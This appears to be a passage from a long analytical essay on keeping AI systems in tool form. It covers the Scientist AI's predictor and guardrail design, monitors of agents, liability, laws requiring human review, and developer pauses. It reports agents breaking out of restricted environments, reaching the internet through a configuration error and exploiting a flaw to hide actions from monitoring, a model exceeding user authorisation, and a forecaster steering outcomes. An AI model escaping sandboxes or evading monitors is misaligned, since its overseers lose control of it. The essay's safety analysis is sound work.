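In one of the paper's examples, a counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The published probability of a step right becomes the actual probability, within limits of 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A scheming forecaster could steer the counter to +10 by forecasting that a step right is likely whenever the counter is below 10 and unlikely whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because left and right are mirror images, and any pull towards +10 would have to come with an equal pull towards −10. But it could still steer the counter towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

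The bank is more like this exception. A run and a quiet week have different causes and probabilities, so the symmetry may rule out very little. The protection comes mainly from the simpler rule that nothing in training may depend on what forecasts cause. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the two rules to future work.

### Who chooses the bank's forecast

A consequence-invariant Predictor gains nothing by causing the run, but 40% and 98% are still both accurate once published, and something has to choose between them. In the Scientist AI, separate code does this. It looks for a forecast *q* that satisfies

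*q* = *Q*(run | the newspaper publishes *q*)

and finds both. It then applies a written rule that people can inspect, such as choosing the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm, and selects 40%.

A guardrail then checks whether to release the forecast. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm with and without the forecast's release, and compares the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose a bank run has a 15% chance if the newspaper publishes nothing. Publishing a forecast of 40% raises the log-odds by 1.3, and publishing one of 98% raises them by 5.6. A limit of 2 on the increase would allow only the 40% forecast, while a limit of 1 would block both.

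The design moves the choice out of the Predictor's training, where nobody can see it, and into a few lines of code that a regulator or a worried depositor could read. This is an improvement, but the rule in that code can still be a bad one. A newspaper that sells more copies during a panic could write a rule that picks 98%, and the Predictor would still supply honest figures.

### The safety bound

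The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm could get dangerous answers past it. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor. It groups all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are, overall, from the ones the evidence supports. For a given harm, it then shows that at every stage of training

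P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

The proof is short, and its result depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users severely, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power 10,000,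 or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They call this figure illustrative and say the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence matters here because a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. If one Predictor in a thousand failed to recognise a certain kind of manipulation, that Predictor might approve all 10,000 replies. *R* would then be at least 0.001, however many replies the harm required. The argument works better for harms that need many unrelated mistakes than for harms that need the same mistake repeated.

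The argument for a small *C* is that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is plausible, and it's where consequence invariance matters most. But nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. The paper proposes searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar overall accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

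Small risks can also add up across answers. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 0.1% and the guardrail allows each answer to raise its log-odds by up to 0.1. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds by the full 0.1 and the effects added up, the chance would rise to about 13%, even though every answer passed the guardrail. The paper recognises this problem and suggests giving the whole system a risk budget to divide among its answers.

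### What remains untested

The theorem covers only the danger that the Predictor itself behaves as if it had a harmful goal. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, people who use accurate answers to do harm, or interactions between several Predictors. It measures danger by what the training data could reveal, so the guardrail would miss a hazard that left no trace in that data. The designers also have to define harm. The network might have beliefs that it can't put into words, although the paper argues that using them to cause harm would still require the same coordinated mistakes.

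The paper reports no experiments and leaves most of the testing to future work. One publication on LawZero's research page is experimental, but it tests existing language models, not the Scientist AI. Those models, which had 8 billion to 32 billion weights, could often detect when researchers had tampered with their internal signals. The result shows that such models may detect more about their own processing than one would expect, which is a reason for wanting a different design.

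Researchers could run a useful first test without a frontier model. They could train two small forecasters for a simulated bank, rewarding only one for its accuracy after publication, and count the bank runs each caused. They could then make both forecasters larger and see whether the difference lasted. This would test consequence invariance, but not whether the Predictor can learn from claims what is true.

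### Monitors and research aids

LawZero intends to use the Predictor first to check the actions of other companies' agents. This suits a market where agents are already in demand. In the talk abstract *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio names the commercial value of automating human tasks as one of the forces behind agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the likely consequences, while other controls would verify the patch independently and limit what the agent could do.

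Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model checks an agent's actions, suggests that firms would use a better check if they had one. Such a check would do a human reviewer's job at a fraction of the cost, which would also make it cheaper to let agents run without people. A predictor sold as a monitor competes with human reviewers rather than with agents, so its success would probably lead to more autonomy for agents.

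A monitor also has to keep up with the agents it checks. If it wrongly clears 1% of harmful actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 100 different harmful actions under pressure to finish a task has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find such errors much as people find jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). He proposes that the Predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject any action for which the estimate is too low. This should help when the Predictor gives low estimates for unfamiliar cases, but not when it gives a high estimate for a wrong answer.

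The other intended use is research. LawZero expects the Predictor to suggest hypotheses and estimate their probabilities in fields such as medicine and climate science. It can't run experiments, which Gwern considers an important way for a system to learn. This limitation should matter little where a technician can run the few tests it suggests, as in the search for a toxic dose, but much more where learning takes millions of quick trials.

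### Whether it can arrive in time

According to Wiblin, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by spring 2026. That is less than a tenth of what the start-up Adept had raised by 2023 to build a commercial assistant. LawZero hoped to reach hundreds of millions of dollars with government support, but a Predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions.

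Wiblin cites unnamed critics who say that the approach may prove less sound in practice than in theory, and that the leading models are advancing so fast that it will arrive too late to matter. The second criticism also applies to using a Predictor to monitor an agent. The Predictor can be worse than the agent at writing software, but it must understand what the agent's software would do, and that gets harder with each generation of agents.

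Bengio replies that the design can reuse most of what companies already have, including their network designs, raw text and training methods. It could therefore cost no more than an ordinary model of the same size, and he thinks it might reason better. He also says that, given the stakes, it would be irrational not to try, even without a guarantee of success. The stakes are a good reason to fund the research, but they don't make it more likely to finish in time.

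Wiblin doubted that the Scientist AI would be more capable, because companies would surely be spending more on it if they thought so. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to the current recipe. Both explanations could be true in April 2026, but the first no longer applied once the paper came out. Wiblin then said that if a leading company moved 20% of its staff to the new approach and it failed, the company would fall behind its main rival. A company that is already behind has less to lose and might take the risk. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a likely candidate.

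Consequence invariance also rules out the usual way companies improve a product, which is to release it, see how people respond and keep the version that does best. A larger budget wouldn't remove this restriction. The Predictor's developers may record what happened after a release and use it in a later round of training, but they can't reward a version for having made it happen. They couldn't make a change like YouTube's switch to rewarding recommendations for their later effects.

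### Turning the predictor into an agent

Bengio's plans go beyond monitors. He told 80,000 Hours that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals", and that LawZero's next step is to build one from the Predictor. The simplest version asks the Predictor about each possible action *a* in a situation *c* and chooses the one with the highest

*Q*(the user's goal and the safety goal are both met | *c*, *a*)

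This resembles the calculation made by the tool Karnofsky described in 2012, but here the system also acts on the answer. Suppose a bank wants to keep its deposits during a week of rumours.

| Action | Chance of keeping the deposits | Chance of keeping them without serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Publish audited accounts | 60% | 59% |
| Raise interest rates | 70% | 65% |
| Post messages from invented depositors | 85% | 5% |

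An agent that considered only deposits would invent depositors, but with the safety goal included, it raises interest rates instead. The Predictor supplies every figure in the table, and none of the actions benefits it, so the agent's only goals are the ones people wrote into the question.

This was a change of emphasis more than a retreat. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio had already presented non-agentic AI as a possible first step toward safe agents. He now says he could have explained this better, since he talked mostly about predictors without goals.

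But searching for the best action requires a much more reliable Predictor than answering questions does. Suppose the Predictor mistakes a harmful action for a safe and effective one once in every 10,000 actions it evaluates. An agent that compares 50,000 actions will encounter about five such mistakes, and they will tend to rank near the top because the agent chooses whatever looks best. Bengio wants to prevent this by using the Predictor's estimates of its own reliability and by changing how the part that proposes actions is trained. He says the same kind of mathematics will support both the Predictor and the agent. However, the 2026 paper explicitly excludes the safety of agents built on the Predictor, and in July LawZero still described such agents as current research.

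In the extension, Bengio concedes Gwern's economic argument and no longer relies on customers settling for advice. But he disputes that a good agent must learn by being rewarded for results. If an agent built from an honest predictor did the same work at a similar price, firms could have autonomous agents without the habits that reward training seems to encourage. That would be a better answer than asking firms to give up agents, because competition would no longer favour the more dangerous design.

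The evidence so far doesn't favour such an agent on long tasks. Models became much better at long tasks during the same years that companies trained them with rewards on whole tasks. Such an agent could also need more computation. An ordinary agent writes its next action directly, while one that compared 20 options at each of 100 steps would need 2,000 predictions, or 20,000 if it averaged ten lines of reasoning for each. Training a network to propose good actions would cut that number, but it would bring back the problem of the network learning to exploit the Predictor's mistakes.

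The operator can also remove the safety goal. In the bank's case, leaving it out of the question raises the chance of keeping the deposits from 70% to 85%, which might tempt an operator with nervous shareholders. Bengio accepts that someone could remove the guardrail, or even tell an AI to fend for itself. He therefore thinks the technical work also needs international agreements that commit countries to developing advanced AI safely and not using it to dominate others.

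## What keeps a system in tool form

A firm gains by dropping human approval when a review costs more than the losses it prevents. It may still keep approval if a more limited system meets its needs, if it must pay for more of the damage the system causes, or if a law or its AI supplier requires approval.

### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that companies would have little reason to build a general agent. People value AI for particular services, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. Customers will keep wanting new services, but AI can help develop those too. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. Together the services could do anything a general agent could, while each had a limited task and stayed the same until its developers replaced it.

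Drexler partly answers Gwern's claim that systems learn better by acting. He agrees that experience matters, but he separates the system that acts from the process that learns. Self-driving cars, for example, send their records to the manufacturer, which trains a new version, tests it and then installs it in every car. Pooling experience also reduces how much human advice each car needs. Suppose a car needs a person's advice the first time it meets each of 10,000 unusual situations. A car that learned alone would need help 10,000 times, but if 100,000 cars share what they learn, each needs help an average of 0.1 times. A manufacturer can easily provide that much help, though by then people are approving almost none of the cars' actions.

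Drexler accepts that the need for speed will lead people to hand over tactical decisions, as in missile defence and trading. He expects them to keep strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, the criteria are vaguer and there is more time. American planners, for example, have revised nuclear strategy over decades, even though it includes very fast responses. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and even a hurried leader can pick one from a list. Under the break-even rule, the time and effort needed to review a strategy are small compared with the harm a bad one could do.

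Even if a system makes only tactical decisions, many of them together can amount to a strategic one. If a purchasing agent picks the cheapest supplier for each of 1,000 parts, the company may end up dependent on a single supplier even though no manager chose that.

Another objection is that separate services may lose to one integrated system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agrees in his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* that services will probably come first, because structured systems need less computing power. But he thinks deep learning has shown that a system trained on a whole task works better than one assembled from parts, as happened in computer vision and language processing. Integration also saves time. If a job passes through 20 services and a person spends a minute checking each handover, the checks take 20 minutes. If an agent does the whole job and the person checks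 only the result, that might take one minute.

Shah was right about the models, since a single language model now translates, writes code and answers legal questions. But a general model can still do narrow jobs. A firm can use the same model to propose a plan, criticise it and estimate its cost, with separate prompts and permissions for each role, and keeping the roles apart takes little effort. Drexler's update, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, still describes general intelligence as something a flexible system of services can have. In software repair, a fixed sequence of stages beat a free-running agent when both used GPT-4o, but elaborate scaffolds lost much of their advantage over a simple loop as models improved.

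Even if Drexler is right, his argument doesn't show that the approval step will be kept. His services include agents with limited tasks, such as self-driving cars. He also wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make general agents easier to build. He thought somebody would probably build one unless others actively prevented it.

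### Narrow sets of actions

High-frequency trading has some of the most autonomous AI in use, but someone who works in the industry has pointed out that trading firms tightly limit what their systems can do. A program might be able to place and cancel orders for 50 listed shares without human approval, but unable to do anything else, such as send an email or copy itself to another computer.

Small orders can still add up to a huge loss, so the firm also limits the program's total position and daily losses. These limits give the firm a fair idea of the worst that can happen.

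Narrow permissions make an agent safer, but they also make approval less worthwhile. The shop in the earlier example had no financial reason to review refunds below $417, so if it caps its agent's refunds at $400, it can drop approval altogether. Because narrow permissions replace the approval step, they make agents acceptable rather than keeping systems in tool form.

Limits on a system's actions work when a firm can list the useful actions in advance. That's possible for refunds and share orders, but much harder for managing a project, where an assistant is useful partly because it can deal with things nobody listed. A coding agent may have only one type of action, running commands, but that covers nearly everything a computer can do. Restricting it to ten commands still leaves 100,000 possible sequences of five steps, and nobody can inspect them all beforehand.

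### Making the firm pay

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. When Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

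In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline's chatbot only gave advice, and Moffatt bought the ticket himself. Air Canada was still liable, so a firm can't count on avoiding liability by keeping its AI in an advisory role. Liability gives firms a reason to check what their AI says or does, whether it is a tool or an agent.

The insurer from the earlier example shows how much liability it takes to save a review. Each wrongly rejected claim costs the insurer $400 and the customer another $1,600, and a $5 review catches 60% of errors. If the insurer has to pay a share *s* of its customers' losses and *q* is the AI's error rate, a review saves it

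0.6*q* × ($400 + $1,600*s*)

The insurer keeps the review when this is more than $5.

| AI's error rate | Harm a review prevents, to insurer and customer together | Share of customers' losses the insurer must bear before it keeps the review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $24.00 | 1% |
| 1% | $12.00 | 27% |
| 0.5% | $6.00 | 79% |
| 0.4% | $4.80 | No share is enough |

At an error rate of 2%, even very weak liability is enough to make the insurer keep the review. As the AI improves, the law has to make the insurer pay for more of the damage to have the same effect. In the last row, even full liability isn't enough, but by then the review costs more than the harm it prevents, so dropping it is reasonable.

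The size of *s* depends on how many victims notice the error, complain and win. Moffatt went to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, and many people wouldn't. If one wronged customer in ten recovers the full loss, *s* is 10%, and the insurer drops the review once the error rate falls below about 1.5%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that new AI regulation shouldn't exempt companies from civil liability, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Keeping that liability would preserve the incentive for review but not strengthen it.

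Liability can also keep a person in place to take the blame. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge held responsible both the lawyer who had used ChatGPT for the research and the one who had signed the brief. A company that sells AI to professionals therefore has a commercial reason to sell advice and leave the final act to its customers. This is one of the few pressures that directly favour tools, but it is just as strong when customers approve the AI's work without reading it.

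Insurance can give a firm a reason to keep human approval when a rare disaster could cause more damage than the firm can pay for. Suppose a company worth $5 million runs a payment agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 million loss to others. Having staff approve the 2,000 largest payments would cost $10,000 a year and cut that chance by 80%. Because the company can lose only $5 million, approval reduces its expected loss by $4,000 a year, which is less than approval costs. For an insurer covering the full $50 million, approval would reduce the expected loss by $40,000 a year. The insurer could offer the company a $30,000 annual discount for keeping approval, and both would gain.

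But the company has no reason to buy $50 million of cover unless a law or a customer insists on it, as governments do with car insurance. Insurers also need records of past losses to set a price, and few exist for agents. Insurers rely on accidents happening at different times, but a fault in one popular model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk, and since January 2026 the standard policy wording that many American insurers use has included optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion makes a rich company more careful because it has to bear the loss itself, but it has little effect on a company that the loss would bankrupt.

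### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. A firm can still fully automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or another law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene. The article therefore often guarantees an appeal to a human after the decision rather than human approval before it.

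In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to something very close to a tool. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed it to banks, which decided whether to lend. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. On this reasoning, a company whose software only gives advice is still subject to the rule if the people who receive the advice nearly always follow it.

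Governments have also banned leaving particular decisions to AI alone. In September 2026, California did so for employers' decisions to fire workers. Without such a law, employers would spend too little on reviewing these decisions, because an employer that wrongly fires a worker may lose little, while the worker loses an income.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and lending, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output and stop it. But the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where in most cases two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other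 uses, a company could comply with an agent that works on its own while a supervisor is able to interrupt it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July, an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. This gives firms at least 16 more months to organise work around agents. Putting a person back into a process usually costs more than keeping one there. Britain kept the EU's privacy rule after leaving the union but passed a law in 2025 that lets firms automate most significant decisions, as long as people can contest them.

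### Reviewers who only sign

A law can require human review more easily than it can require careful review. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour, a careful five-minute review costs the firm $5 and a 1.2-second glance costs two cents, so a firm that wants only to comply will prefer the glance.

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a large health insurer, software flagged claims where the test didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The software was a simple matching program, so the problem of cursory review isn't specific to advanced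 AI.

Courts can sometimes detect this. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam considered Uber's practice of closing drivers' accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic, so it applied Article 22 as though no person had been involved. But the drivers had to sue to get that result, and few people who lose a job or a loan will do so.

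Even reviewers who are trying may miss a lot. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists could examine the scans themselves, so they had more information than someone who reads a one-line permission request. Anthropic's testers, who had only such requests, refused just 13.6% of dangerous commands.

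A required reviewer is therefore most useful when somebody measures the reviewing. A regulator could ask for records of how long reviewers spend and how often they overrule the system. It could also require firms to plant known errors, which Yin and colleagues suggest as a way for firms to keep their reviewers alert. Without such checks, the law may still help rejected applicants by giving them a named person to complain to, but it won't stop many errors.

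### Developers holding back

The companies that build the most capable models can also restrict them. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research. The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. Anthropic paused, for several weeks, some of its riskier training environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks.

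OpenAI went further in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training, evaluating and internally running its most capable models with tools. The pause did what advocates of tool AI want, because a model without tools can only return text. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

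During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company now bars internet access during this training. This leaves the agents with fewer ways to act. The article also reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

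OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. This was a more direct commercial sacrifice than the pause, since OpenAI gave up a product it had already paid to build. But the fault was specific to acting, and the obvious response is to train a successor that stays within its scope rather than sell a model that only advises.

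### Agreeing to slow down

A company that restrains itself loses ground to rivals that don't, so company leaders have looked for a way to restrain themselves together. In August, Siegler compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when everyone must slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement of that kind (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

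The most concrete step since then came on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits, which could change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

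*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for some of the delay. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The waiting period would slow the part of AI development that is most likely to speed up. Amodei wants a law that sets it at 60 to 90 days and lets an agency extend it. Suppose a model helps build its successor, and the work takes 120 days. A 14-day wait makes each generation take 12% longer. If AI later cut the work to 10 days, the same wait would more than double the total time, and a 90-day wait would make it ten times as long. With a 90-day wait for each model, there could be only about four generations a year, however fast the work became. The wait gives people time to study each model but doesn't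 require them to reach a conclusion. A company could keep using its previous model in the meantime.

None of these measures is meant to keep AI in tool form. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, and he objects to AI building its successor with no human involvement, not to AI acting for customers. Between his two essays, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, which meant it was removing the approval step from existing models while slowing the development of new ones. Those policies are compatible if its automated checks are good enough, but they show that slower development doesn't mean more human approval.

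The measures may not even delay agents for long. Freedom Bunker, a website hostile to Amodei's proposals, reported in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. Six weeks would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front of the field to set a good example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

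Under an agreement to slow down, no company would lose customers to a rival that had promised the same. However, competitors who make such an agreement may be breaking competition law. UA.News reports that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Legislation would remove that doubt and bind companies that don't want to join. Amodei argues that voluntary restraint isn't enough because a single company that ignores it could endanger the public. In their statement, Altman and Brockman don't specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, disagrees that a slowdown is needed.

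### Models that anyone can run

In September, OpenAI could stop its best models from using tools because the models ran on its own machines. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, because people keep their copies and can train the model to stop refusing or asking for permission. If the developer later decides to pause, the decision affects only its next model.

This means that restraint by the leading companies can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. If open models are a year behind the best closed ones, a company that withholds a capability can expect outsiders to have something similar about a year later. The company can use that year to improve its security or warn others. Since Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open models, an American law alone wouldn't solve this. In his September essay, Amodei also called for coordination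 with China on safety, while keeping export controls on chips.

His proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a regulator would set the threshold. UA.News points out that this decision would determine whether developers of open models have to comply. A high threshold would leave most of them free to publish models that are already capable enough to act as agents, while a low one would burden small developers and researchers whose models pose little danger.

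Open weights do much less damage to rules that apply to the user. A bank that uses a free Chinese model to refuse loans has the same duties under Article 22 as one that pays OpenAI, and an airline is just as responsible for a chatbot it runs itself. A careful firm may even benefit from running its own model, because no supplier can change the approval settings in an update. These rules fail against people who don't care about the law or can't be identified. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many of those people would have to rent it from a company that a government can regulate. That check doesn't cover small models that run on an ordinary computer, and each generation of them can do more than the last.
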